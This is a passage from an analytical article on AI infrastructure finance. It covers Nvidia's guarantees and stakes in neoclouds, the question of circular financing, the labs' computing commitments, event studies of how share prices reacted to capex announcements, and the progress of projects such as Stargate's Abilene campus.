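| Guarantees of AI clouds' leases | $3.5 billion | If a cloud defaults on its rent |

Nvidia could end up paying very little of what it has guaranteed. Its guarantees had grown to $118 billion by October (International Business Times, *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion*, 2026), but it had paid nothing under them by October 25 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25*, 2026).

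The agreements with AI clouds, or neoclouds, are the most unusual. A neocloud buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia promises to rent whatever computing the neocloud can't sell. The neocloud can sell the capacity to someone else at a better price at any time, and each sale reduces what Nvidia owes. In some cases Nvidia also gets a share of the revenue. The arrangement works like insurance against a shortage of customers, which makes lenders more willing to finance the neocloud. In June 2026 Nvidia agreed to backstop the purchase of about $15 billion of its equipment by Firmus, the Australian neocloud whose listing failed that autumn.

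Lenders usually won't finance the whole cost of a project, so Nvidia also buys shares in neoclouds, which helps them pay the rest. It has invested or agreed to invest more than $7 billion this way, according to Parekh. It has put nearly $50 billion into the labs, according to Fortune.

### When supplier credit makes demand look larger

Suppliers have long lent to their customers. Nvidia lets some customers with good credit ratings pay later for large orders, which helped raise the amount customers owed it by $24.6 billion in the first half of its fiscal year. This is ordinary trade credit. The customers could have borrowed the money elsewhere, and they will pay with money from their own businesses.

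Supplier finance is harder to judge when the customer could not have bought without it. Suppose a supplier sells a neocloud $10 billion of chips that cost $2.5 billion to make, which is roughly Nvidia's margin. It also buys $2 billion of new shares in the neocloud, which puts that money towards the chips. The supplier reports $10 billion of sales. That is a fair description if the neocloud succeeds, because the supplier sold some chips and made a sound investment. If the neocloud fails and the shares become worthless, the supplier has received only $8 billion net, so its sales figure was a quarter too high, though it still made $5.5 billion after the cost of the chips.

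With margins this high, a supplier with chips to spare could lend a doubtful customer the entire $10 billion and expect to gain as long as the chance of repayment was better than 25%. An investor who saw only the sales figure might take the order as evidence that people want more AI, even though it partly reflects how little chips cost to make.

Nvidia's defenders reply that it has no chips to spare. Kress said on December 1 that demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). If Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else for cash, it would lose money by giving them to a customer who might not pay, so it would need some other reason to finance customers. Parekh suggests that Nvidia wants large customers that will stay with it, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta buy its chips while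 designing their own. Nvidia also needs finished buildings with power before it can sell more chips, and its guarantees help to get those built.

This defence is persuasive for the chips that Nvidia sells now, but weaker for the Ohio project. The first phase there will open in 2028 at the earliest, and nobody knows whether chips will still be scarce then.

### Whether the cash comes from outside

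A practical test for circular financing is whether the money for the chips ultimately comes from the lab's own customers or from the chip supplier. If Nvidia invests in a lab and the lab uses that money to buy Nvidia's chips, the money returns to Nvidia.

In the first half of its fiscal year, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies and had revenue of $177.8 billion. Even if those companies had spent all of that money on Nvidia chips in the same period, it would account for less than a quarter of Nvidia's sales. Hyperscalers bought about 55% of its data centre products in the July quarter, and they have large businesses of their own. Kress estimated that the leading labs would provide about 15% of data centre revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes.

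The 15% estimate understates the labs' importance if it leaves out chips that cloud companies buy to serve them. Anthropic had pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent, Microsoft and SpaceX by its first public filing, according to Kahn, and OpenAI signed its $300 billion contract with Oracle. EconoTimes put the cloud companies' total backlog at $2.5 trillion. If that total includes all these contracts, the two labs account for more than a quarter of it. An investor who treats the backlog as independent evidence of demand for chips is relying heavily on the same two companies.

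Nvidia's guarantees only partly pass the test. They bring in money from banks and bondholders, who are outside the circle, but a lender who relies on Nvidia's promise has not checked very hard whether anyone needs the data centre. Only revenue from people who use AI can show whether it is needed.

Anthropic does fairly well by this stricter standard. In the first half of 2026 its customers paid it $16.3 billion, more than its whole computing bill, including research. Some of those customers are start-ups that live on investors' money, so not all of the cash comes from outside. OpenAI does worse. It forecasts a $278 billion cash shortfall between 2026 and 2030, so investors and lenders will have to pay a large part of its bills for years. Many companies lose money while they grow, so the shortfall doesn't make OpenAI's demand fake, but OpenAI can keep its promises only if investors and lenders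 go on believing in its growth.

Rising valuations also increase suppliers' profits. When a lab that Nvidia has invested in raises money at a higher price, Nvidia can report a gain on its shares. In the first half, Nvidia gained $23.7 billion on its shareholdings, mostly on paper, which was about a sixth of its profit before tax.

### Why the buyer then has to grow

Once a lab has signed a contract to buy computing, it owes the money whether or not its customers stay. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, according to Kahn, and that it expected its growth rate to decline over time. About 80% of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can use less or leave at short notice.

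Suppose a lab has $100 of revenue, $55 of fixed computing costs and $30 of other costs that it can't quickly cut. The table gives the effect of a change in revenue. The last two rows apply only if the lab's existing computers can handle the extra work.

| Change in revenue | Revenue | Computing as a share of revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a fifth | $80 | 69% | −$5 |
| No change | $100 | 55% | $15 |
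| Rises by a fifth | $120 | 46% | $35 |
| Rises by half | $150 | 37% | $65 |

A fall of a fifth in revenue turns a healthy profit into a loss, and a rise of a fifth more than doubles the profit. If customers pay 20% less for the same amount of AI, revenue falls by a fifth, but the lab still needs all its computers. The average price of tokens on Ramp's index fell by about 20% in October 2026 alone, though heavier use made up for it.

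The 55% is close to the share of revenue that Anthropic actually spent on computing in the first half of 2026, judging by its quarterly costs. Kahn gives a higher total, $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research, which would make the share 74%. A one-fifth fall in revenue would then raise it to about 93%.

Some of this cost could be cut, however. About half of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter was for short-term capacity, which it could give up if customers left. It could also do less research. But it pays extra for short-term capacity and is replacing it with multi-year contracts, so it will have less room to cut in 2028 than it had in 2026.

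Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments would cost about $90 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years. To keep that cost at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $163 billion a year, or 2.4 times its third-quarter pace. It would reach that level in less than two years if it grew by 60% a year, and in almost five if it grew by 20%. Actual payments will be uneven, and some of the commitments are conditional, but Anthropic could not keep paying for long if it stopped growing. It does have time to grow, because it has plenty of cash.

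OpenAI's position is tighter. Rent on the full Ohio campus would be about $19 billion a year. Filling it with equipment at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices would cost around $270 billion, or $54 billion a year over five years. Rent and equipment together would cost $73 billion a year, about twice OpenAI's forecast revenue for 2026. If revenue reaches the $350 billion OpenAI forecasts for 2030, the campus would cost about a fifth of that year's revenue. If revenue grows by 30% a year instead of the 77% implied by that forecast, the campus would cost about 70% of 2030 revenue.

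This need for growth can arise even when investors aren't easily impressed by announcements. A lab may sign a lease because it has customers waiting, then need a high valuation to raise money for the rent until its revenue catches up. To keep growing it needs more computing, so it signs more leases. The two explanations for infrastructure announcements can therefore both be true of the same company, which may sign its first contracts to meet demand and some of the later ones to support its valuation.

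If a lab can't meet its commitments, its suppliers share the loss. According to Parekh, Kress argued in August that Nvidia's risk was limited because it could send its chips to other customers and its commitments would not all fall due at once. Nvidia made a profit of $64.9 billion in its October quarter, according to Technopolis News, and two quarters of profit at that level would cover all its guarantees.

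But OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, and Nvidia would then be selling fewer chips and looking for new tenants in a market with too many data centres. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia, its guarantor, for some of the losses, but it is unlikely to be able to do so if it can't pay its rent.

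## How share prices have responded to spending announcements

OpenAI can pay for its Ohio campus only if investors keep funding it for years, so investors' reactions to promises of more data centres matter. Listed companies can see the reaction in their share price within hours. If shares usually rise on spending news, managers who want a higher price have a reason to exaggerate their plans, but most of that reason disappears if shares usually fall.

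Share prices show how investors value the labs' deal partners and the hyperscalers that build infrastructure for themselves. An announcement's effect on a lab's own valuation can't be seen directly this way, because OpenAI is still private and Anthropic has only just listed.

### Measuring a reaction

Share prices move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with the company. To separate these from the effect of an announcement, economists use an event study. They take a share's daily returns over several months before the announcement, compare them with the market's, and estimate what the share would have done on an ordinary day:

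expected return = a + b × market return

Here a is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, which is usually close to zero, and b is the percentage by which the share tends to move when the market moves 1%. The abnormal return is the part that the market doesn't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on October 29, 2026, the day after it published its results, while the S&P 500 fell 0.3%, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). As an illustration, if Alphabet's shares are expected to move 1.1% for every 1% move in the market, and not to move when the market is flat, the market's fall would explain a drop of about 0.3%. That leaves an abnormal return of −12.3%. Any plausible sensitivity to the market gives nearly the same answer because the market moved so little.

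The choice of market benchmark matters a bit more. Alphabet is so large that the S&P 500 fell that day but would have risen without it. If Alphabet made up 6% of the index, the other companies rose by about 0.5% on average. Measured against them, Alphabet's abnormal return was −13.1%.

Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value after reporting capex of $51.4 billion for the quarter, but it had also missed analysts' forecasts for profit and revenue, so the spending may not have been the only cause. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that its search revenue grew 12% when analysts had expected 15%. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the same quarter, so investors had little reason to doubt that customers wanted the new data centres. The shortfall in search growth was worth only about $1.7 billion of revenue in the quarter, a small amount next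 to the lost market value. Investors seem to have been worried about the future of search as well as the cost of AI.

Leaks can also make the price change on the day of an announcement understate a deal's value. Suppose a deal would add 10% to a company's value, and rumours have led investors to think it is 80% likely. The shares will have risen 8% before the announcement and will rise only about 2% on the day. By the same logic, if a company announces exactly the spending investors expected, its share price may not move, however good or bad the plan is.

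First reactions can also reverse within hours. Amazon's shares dropped about 7% in late trading on October 29, after it missed forecasts and confirmed plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026. The next day they closed only 1.4% lower, while the S&P 500 fell 1.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tumble amid Big Tech earnings misses, AI spending fears* (2026). With b at 1.1, Amazon's abnormal return was +0.6%.

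Microsoft's shares rose about 4% in late trading on October 28 after strong results, then closed slightly lower the next day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026).

Meta's share price also reversed. Early on October 22, *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (Euronews, 2026) reported a gain, but by that morning in New York the shares were down 3%, according to *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026). Meta had just raised the low end of its 2026 capex forecast from $130 billion to $135 billion. But a fund that holds large technology shares was down 2.1% at the same time, so most of Meta's fall was common to the industry. Meta also had billions of dollars in legal settlements in that day's news, which *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) lists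 alongside capex as reducing profit.

Measuring returns over several months avoids these reversals but adds far more noise. If a share's daily return typically differs by 2% from what the overall market's movement would predict, the typical random deviation over 120 trading days is about 22%. A 10% gain or loss over half a year is therefore weak evidence about any one announcement. Researchers reduce the noise by averaging across many announcements. With 400 separate announcements, daily noise of 2% falls to about 0.1%.

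### Capital spending before the AI boom

The best-known study of this kind is McConnell and Muscarella's *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1985). It measured two-day abnormal returns for more than 600 announcements that American companies made about their capital budgets between 1975 and 1981. Industrial companies' shares rose by about 1.3% on average when the company planned to spend more, and fell by a little under 2% when it planned to spend less. Utilities' shares barely moved in either case.

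Regulators set utilities' prices so that a new power station earns roughly the return investors require. Growth at that return adds nothing to a company's value. Industrial companies in the 1970s apparently had projects that earned more.

Oil companies were an exception. Jensen pointed out in 1986 that in those years their shares had tended to fall when they announced more exploration and rise when they cut it. He argued that the companies had more cash than good projects and were spending it anyway.

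Share price reactions to spending announcements partly reflect whether shareholders expect new projects to be worth more than they cost. In the 1970s, shareholders typically expected a small gain. A company that could raise its value by 1.3% just by announcing a bigger budget would have some reason to exaggerate, though not much. Some AI announcements have moved share prices ten or twenty times as much.

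### Companies that sell chips and capacity

The table lists announcements by suppliers and hyperscalers between September 2025 and October 2026. The price changes are not adjusted for market moves, and the last column measures the change from the close on the day of the reaction.

| Trading day | Company | News | Move that day | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 10, 2025 | Oracle | Backlog of $455 billion | +36% | −41% by end of 2025 |
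| Oct 6, 2025 | AMD | 6 GW of chips for OpenAI | +24% | +5% by end of 2025 |
| Oct 13, 2025 | Broadcom | 10 GW of custom chips for OpenAI | +10% | −3% by end of 2025 |
| Oct 30, 2025 | Alphabet | 2025 capex raised to $91–93 billion | +2.5% | +17% by Oct 22, 2026 |
| Oct 30, 2025 | Meta | 2025 capex raised to $70–72 billion, much more to come in 2026 | −11% | +2% by Oct 22, 2026 |
| Oct 30, 2025 | Microsoft | Quarterly capex of $34.9 billion, faster growth ahead | −3% | +1% by Oct 22, 2026 |
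| Oct 31, 2025 | Amazon | 2025 capex of about $125 billion | +10% | −16% by Feb 23, 2026 |
| Jan 29, 2026 | Meta | 2026 capex of $115–135 billion | +10% | −8% by Oct 22, 2026 |
| Jan 29, 2026 | Microsoft | Quarterly capex of $37.5 billion | −10% | +22% by Oct 22, 2026 |
| Feb 6, 2026 | Amazon | 2026 capex of about $200 billion | −5.5% | −2% by Feb 23, 2026 |
| July 23, 2026 | Alphabet | 2026 capex raised to $195–205 billion | −7% | Fell 12.6% on Oct 29 |
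| Oct 29, 2026 | Alphabet | Quarterly capex of $51.4 billion, revenue below forecasts | −12.6% | Too soon to judge |
| Oct 29, 2026 | Microsoft | 2026 capex trimmed to about $170 billion | Slightly lower | Too soon to judge |
| Oct 30, 2026 | Amazon | 2026 capex of about $220 billion confirmed | −1.4% | Too soon to judge |

OpenAI's suppliers made the biggest first-day gains. In under five weeks, Oracle, AMD and Broadcom gained more than $400 billion of market value on the days they announced orders that came mostly or entirely from OpenAI. Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion at the time. The AMD and Broadcom chips were not due until the second half of 2026, and the Oracle contract was to start in 2027.

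Oracle's one-day gain of about $244 billion in market value is the hardest to explain by the contract alone. If Oracle kept a quarter of its $300 billion OpenAI contract as profit, which would be generous for a business that rents out chips, it would earn $75 billion before tax, spread over five years that had not yet started. Investors must have taken the backlog as evidence that many more such contracts would follow, an inference the critics' argument relies on.

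Oracle's shares closed at about $242 the day before the jump and $328 the day after it, but ended the year at about $195. By early December 2026 they had fallen another 44%, to roughly $110, less than half their price before Oracle announced its $455 billion backlog. During those months investors learned how much Oracle would have to borrow and how much of the backlog depended on one customer. Anyone who bought at $328 and held until December 2026 lost about two-thirds of their money.

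AMD and Broadcom kept most of their gains, at least until the end of 2025. About a sixth of Broadcom's rise was the market recovering from a fall on Friday, but its abnormal return was still around 8%. Neither company has to borrow tens of billions of dollars to fill a large chip order. Oracle, by contrast, sells computing and has to build the data centres before it gets paid, so its announcement promised spending as well as sales.

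By January 2026 a large backlog was no longer enough to raise a company's share price. Four months earlier, Oracle's value had risen by a third because of its backlog. In January Microsoft reported a larger backlog of about $625 billion, and its shares fell 10%. OpenAI accounted for some 45% of Microsoft's backlog, a smaller share than of Oracle's. Investors also disliked Microsoft's record capital spending and slightly slower cloud growth, so the backlog may not have caused any of the fall.

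### Companies that spend

Investors had mixed reactions to hyperscalers' spending plans from the start. Semafor's *Silicon Valley giants announce huge AI spending sprees* (2025) noted that Alphabet's shares rose on its bigger capex plans in October 2025, while Microsoft's and Meta's fell on similar plans. Amazon's shares rose the next day.

One obvious difference was whether a company had outside customers for its data centres. Alphabet and Amazon rent computing to others, and both had just reported faster cloud growth. Meta has no cloud customers to share the cost, as Moadel points out, so its shareholders have to trust that better AI will sell more advertising. CRE Daily's *Data Center Capital Markets See Divergence in Big Tech* similarly argued in February 2026 that investors were rewarding companies whose data centre spending was visibly raising revenue.

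This explanation is plausible but can't account for everything. Microsoft has a very large cloud business, yet its shares fell both times. Meta's shares rose 10% in January after it announced a plan that LPL Research's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* describes as a 79% jump in spending. Meta also forecast strong revenue growth in the same earnings report, which probably mattered more to investors than the spending did.

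The fall in Amazon's share price in February is a clearer case of investors objecting to the amount of spending. Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, 60% more than the year before. CRE Daily puts the fall at 5.5%, and Interactive Brokers at 7%. Amazon had missed profit forecasts by only two cents a share. The S&P 500 rose about 2% that day, so even the smaller figure implies an abnormal return of nearly −8%. Alphabet's shares had fallen slightly a day earlier on a spending forecast of up to $185 billion.

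But the first-day reactions in January, which favored Meta over Microsoft, were a poor guide to the following nine months. From their closes on January 29, Microsoft's shares gained 22% and Meta's lost 8%, while the S&P 500 rose about 10%.

Almost all of these announcements came with quarterly results. Announcements of single projects on ordinary days would be a better test, but their effects are too small to measure at companies this large. On February 23, 2026, Amazon announced $12 billion of data centres in Louisiana and its shares fell 2.3%, according to Fintool's *Amazon Bets $12 Billion on Louisiana AI Data Centers as Investors Flee* (2026), an article that Fintool's software wrote. Amazon was worth about $2.2 trillion, so shareholders lost around $50 billion. Worthless campuses would have explained only $12 billion of that, so most of the fall must have had another cause. For the same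 reason, announcing one more campus can hardly raise a hyperscaler's share price noticeably.

Alphabet's July 2026 results come closest to isolating the effect of capex. The company beat forecasts on its main figures, its cloud revenue rose 82% and it raised its capex forecast for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Its shares fell 7%, according to TIKR's *The Earnings Story Ends "If the Hyperscalers Pull Back."* At Alphabet's October value of about $4 trillion, that fall would be a loss of around $280 billion, more than the whole year's capex. Investors were therefore revising their view of several years of spending, which Alphabet had warned would rise significantly again in 2027.

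Alphabet's cash flow probably made this worse. *Alphabet–Intel CapEx Compression*, a newsletter analysis by lorosha, reports that Alphabet's capex of $44.9 billion exceeded its operating cash flow of $39.1 billion, so its free cash flow turned negative for the first time. Shares in chip suppliers also fell. In 2025, larger customer budgets had usually been good news for suppliers. By July, investors seemed to be asking how long customers could keep up the spending.

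Some of the extra spending also goes to higher prices and adds no computing capacity. NYU Stern reported in May 2026 that Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned $170 billion in 2026 capex to higher component prices. Memory makers benefited most, as SK Hynix had already sold all the high-speed memory it would make that year. These price increases move money from the buyer's shareholders to the seller's, so investors can mark down the buyer's shares on such news without doubting demand for AI.

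### What academic studies have found

There is little academic evidence on AI capex itself. The closest study is *AI capex guidance and stock returns*, a bachelor's thesis from Aalto University in Finland that covers five very large American technology companies from 2019 to 2025. It classifies each quarterly report by hand, according to whether the company raised, lowered or left unchanged its capex forecast and whether managers described the spending as AI-related. It then estimates abnormal returns with the market model above, allowing for how far profits beat or missed forecasts.

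Companies that lowered their capex forecasts had higher two-day abnormal returns than companies that left them unchanged. Raising the forecast had no reliable effect, and neither did mentioning AI. Each return can be split into a part that went with changes in analysts' profit forecasts and a remainder, which reflects how much investors will pay for a given forecast. The gain from lowering capex forecasts came mostly from the remainder, meaning that investors mainly valued the same expected profits more highly.

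This result is the opposite of what McConnell and Muscarella found for industrial companies, whose shares fell when they cut spending, and it looks more like the pattern for oil companies. It also contradicts a simple version of the critics' argument, because if investors rewarded companies just for mentioning AI alongside a large spending figure, that effect should have appeared in the thesis's results.

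However, the thesis is a small study, with at most 140 observations from five companies reporting four times a year for seven years. These companies rarely cut their capex forecasts, so the main result probably depends on a handful of quarters. A study of this subject can't easily be much larger. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* that the surge in technology capex came from fewer than half a dozen companies over two years. These companies also report within days of each other, and the same worries affect them all at once, so four results in one week provide less evidence than four separate tests would.

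Larger event studies cover other kinds of events. Kurter and Bhatti, in *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, looked at 138 announcements by 53 large British companies that were adopting AI, not building data centres for others to use. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases of new models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Over the three days around a release, companies whose shares had recently tracked AI most closely outperformed those whose shares had tracked it least closely by an average of 1.1 percentage points. The gap was only about 0.3 points for releases by other developers.

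Investors seem to pay more for shares in AI-related companies when a leading lab shows that its technology has improved. If so, a lab might impress them more by releasing a good model than by announcing another gigawatt of data center capacity.

### Neoclouds and the cost of borrowing

Neoclouds depend on lenders far more than hyperscalers do, and their shares fell much further in October 2026. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell 15% to 20% in a week, according to Parekh. The Nasdaq fell 4.5% in the week to October 16, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Earnings Put AI Spending Under Scrutiny After Tech Stock Slide* (2026). If neocloud shares normally move twice as much as the index, the market's fall accounts for 9 percentage points of their drop and leaves 6 to 11 points unexplained.

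The most likely reason is higher interest rates, which can make a profitable contract unprofitable. Suppose a neocloud borrows $10 billion to buy servers for a customer, and expects them to earn $1.2 billion a year after running costs and depreciation. At 6%, it pays $600 million a year in interest and keeps $600 million. At 15%, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds that week, it pays $1.5 billion and loses $300 million. Announcing the contract should raise its share price in the first case and lower it in the second. CoreWeave had borrowed much of its existing debt at lower rates, so the 15% applies to growth it hasn't yet financed, including the growth its announcements promise.

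Shareholders remained more forgiving than lenders. Weber and colleagues note that by mid-October CoreWeave's shares had fallen 30% in a few weeks but were still 60% above their 2025 listing price. The shares fell much further over the next three weeks. Shareholders can make many times their money if AI demand keeps growing, and the most they can lose is their stake. Lenders earn only interest if things go well, so they care mainly about the chance of default. For a company that borrows, a large announcement may therefore please shareholders but make the next loan more expensive. Event studies of share prices don't measure that effect on borrowing costs.

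Investors also became more selective about promised capacity. Nscale filed in September to list its shares at a valuation of $35 billion, based on contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic, but most of its promised megawatts were not yet running. Weber and colleagues thought the listing looked uncertain by mid-October. The neocloud Lambda had pulled or postponed its listing, according to Parekh.

Insiders who sell early can make a lot of money from a rise in the share price that lasts only a few months, even if the price later falls below where it started, as Oracle's did. Weber and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that CoreWeave's founders had sold $3.3 billion of shares since the company listed in March 2025. Founders commonly sell some of their shares after a listing, and these sales don't show that CoreWeave's founders exaggerated anything.

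### Did the reaction change as rates rose?

Borrowing was much cheaper when investors were bidding up Oracle, AMD and Broadcom. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was around 4% in October 2025. A year later it passed 5.30%, its highest since 2002, before easing to 4.94% on October 29. Over that year, suppliers' shares gained less from spending announcements, and investors reacted worse to hyperscalers' capex. Meta's shares dropped more than 5% in late trading in the spring of 2026 after it raised its capex range to between $125 billion and $145 billion, according to AllMind's *Tech giants’ results show rosy outlook for AI boom*. Alphabet's fell 7% when it raised its own forecast in July. In October Meta's shares rose and then fell after it raised the bottom of its range again.

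Interest rates don't explain all of this, because the hyperscalers were also running out of spare cash. Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow went from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion in a year. The bond market matters much more to a company once it has to borrow for data centres instead of paying for them from its own profits. S&P Global (2026) identifies this move from cash to debt, before the spending has proved profitable, as the main risk of the buildout. It counts $1.1 trillion of capex by five hyperscalers over the past five years, and analysts expect another $5.3 trillion by 2030. Rates rose as cash ran short, so a dozen or so announcements aren't enough to show which mattered more.

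Daily movements don't support a simple explanation based on interest rates either. Bond yields fell on October 29, the day of Alphabet's record loss, though lower borrowing costs should have helped its shares. Yields also fell sharply on October 22, when the Nasdaq lost 2.6%, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). Worried investors were selling AI shares and buying government bonds, which pushes yields down. Over several months, rates may have made investors more sensitive to bad news without causing the falls on particular days.

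### What the reactions mean for the incentive to announce

Hyperscalers seem to have little incentive to exaggerate their spending plans. Their shares fell most times they raised capex in 2026, and no single project is large enough to lift them by much. Meta still raised the bottom of its 2026 range from $115 billion to $135 billion over nine months. A company that cared mainly about the next day's share price would have stopped, or announced low figures and quietly spent more. This suggests that hyperscalers spend because they expect demand or fear competitors.

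A falling share price is evidence against the idea that managers spend to please investors, but it is what one would expect if they overspend for their own reasons. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls a majority of its votes, so other shareholders can't force the company to change course. The oil companies Jensen studied also kept exploring while their shares fell.

A fall in the share price also doesn't show that investors would have preferred a smaller budget. Event studies measure how prices respond to the difference between an announcement and what investors expected. If investors had expected Alphabet to spend $190 billion and it had announced $150 billion, they might have concluded that it was short of customers, and the shares might have fallen further. The Aalto thesis is evidence against this, since it found that cuts went with higher returns. Microsoft's shares made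 no lasting gain after its small cut in October 2026, but the company had blamed late deliveries by suppliers, not weaker demand.

Suppliers and neoclouds had a much stronger incentive to announce deals in the autumn of 2025, when Oracle's value rose by about a third after it reported a jump in contracted future revenue, than they did by the end of 2026. The incentive lasted long enough for companies to sign and announce several of the largest deals of the boom.

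Share prices may also affect spending. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measured how strongly companies' shares were moving with AI on September 26, 2025, and followed their capex over the next three quarters. Companies whose shares were more closely tied to AI increased their spending faster. Among companies with the same spending the year before, those whose shares were one standard deviation (a typical gap between companies) more closely tied to AI had about 9.6% higher capex. The result held after controlling for industry and other company characteristics.

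Investors may have spotted which companies had profitable uses for AI before those companies spent the money. Managers may also have spent more because investors were eager to pay for it, or because high share prices made it easy to raise cash. The study can't separate these possibilities. But a company could build too much to support its valuation even if its shares never rose on the day of an announcement, because its high share price may already have reflected the expected spending.

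## What became of the largest announced projects

In September and October 2025, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom announced plans to supply OpenAI with a combined 26 GW of chips and systems over several years, which lifted their shares. In late November 2026, Epoch AI, which tracks data centres by satellite, had records of 99 AI sites around the world. Those sites had a combined 15.7 GW of computing power across all companies.

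### Counting what is running

Epoch AI estimates a site's IT power, the most its computers can draw, from permits, company statements, satellite images of cooling equipment and, where possible, chip counts. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%, which brings the total power of the 99 sites to about 20.4 GW.

Epoch AI reports in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch adds a planned site only after construction has started, so its records are good evidence of how fast companies build but can't show how many projects never started construction. In September, the records covered about 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch's *AI data centers*.

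A site with nothing running can still be on schedule. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* notes that builders have typically taken two to two and a half years to go from clearing land to reaching a gigawatt. A campus announced for an empty field in September 2025 would normally reach a gigawatt in late 2027 or early 2028.

The table shows what became of the largest announced projects. Its rows overlap because the Oracle deal, the Abilene expansion and the SoftBank sites are all parts of Stargate.

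| Announced | Project | Headline | Legal form at the time | Later changes | IT power running at the latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Stargate | $500 billion, 10 GW | Public target | Seven US sites with over 9 GW planned | 824 MW, all at Abilene |
| March 2025 | xAI's Colossus 2, Memphis | No headline sum | Completed purchase of a warehouse | Anthropic now uses part of it | 1,246 MW |
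| July 2025 | Oracle's supply deal with OpenAI | Over $300 billion, 4.5 GW | Signed agreement | Sites under construction, most capacity due in 2028 | None |
| July 2025 | Meta's Prometheus, Ohio | 1 GW | Public target for Meta's own site | None of note | 676 MW |
| July 2025 | Meta's Hyperion, Louisiana | 5 GW | Public target, with construction begun | About 2.1 GW of IT power due by the end of 2029 | None |
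| September 2025 | Expansion at Abilene | 600 MW | Public target | OpenAI dropped it | None for OpenAI |
| September 2025 | SoftBank's sites at Lordstown and Milam | 1.5 GW within 18 months | Public target | Lordstown is mostly a factory; Milam due at the end of 2028 | None |
| September 2025 | Nvidia and OpenAI | Up to $100 billion, 10 GW | Letter of intent | Nvidia bought $30 billion of shares instead | None under the letter |
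| August 2026 | OpenAI's campus in Pike County, Ohio | 10 GW of power supply, about 8 GW leased | Signed 20-year leases | First 800 MW due in 2028 | None |
| September 2026 | Nscale | $35 billion valuation sought | Signed customer contracts | Listing in doubt by mid-October | Less than half of what it had promised |

### Stargate

The joint venture that OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and MGX launched did little of the building itself. In mid-2025, heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that the venture had not signed any contracts and that Oracle and OpenAI were going ahead without SoftBank. The firm commitments came from separate deals, such as the agreement Oracle and OpenAI signed in July 2025 for 4.5 GW of new capacity, worth more than $300 billion according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate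 Venture*.

In September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank added five sites to Stargate, bringing the planned total to nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion over three years (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it was on course to have the full 10 GW committed by the end of that year, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported that the seven American sites had over 9 GW planned by April 2026, and judged that there was still time to finish by 2029. If planned sites count as committed, OpenAI came close to its target.

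The only Stargate site running is in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe, the developer, began clearing land there in May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. That was about eight months before the $500 billion Stargate announcement, so the announcement can't have prompted the site's development.

The Abilene campus has eight buildings with about 103 MW of IT power each. The first started up in September 2025, and Oracle told investors a year later that it had delivered six. Oracle gave no date for the last two, but Epoch infers from the pace of construction that they were running by early November 2026. If so, the campus has 824 MW of IT power and roughly 1.15 GW of total power, which is close to the planned 1.2 GW, and it reached that size in 2026, the completion year heise online had reported.

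Outside trackers can easily count buildings as running too early. In April 2026 Epoch counted four buildings as running. Five days later Oracle said that 200 MW was operational, the capacity of two buildings, and Epoch changed its date for the other two to late May. SynMax, a company that sells energy data, flew thermal cameras over the site that spring and also found two buildings operating, according to its *Vulcan Weekly Research*.

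The Stargate partners could build every gigawatt they promised and spend far less than the $500 billion they announced. Epoch puts the cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion, and its estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* and *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* add another $157 billion. At the same cost per megawatt, the New Mexico site would add about $66 billion. That makes about $255 billion for nearly all of the 9 GW, half of the announced amount. The announcement does match the low end of what Nvidia has quoted, $50 billion per gigawatt, which comes to $500 billion for ten gigawatts. The $500 billion may also include replacement chips, power plants or sites abroad.

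Epoch describes a plan to expand the Abilene campus from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW. OpenAI had dropped the expansion by April 2026 and said it would put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then agreed to work with Crusoe on the adjacent 900 MW site.

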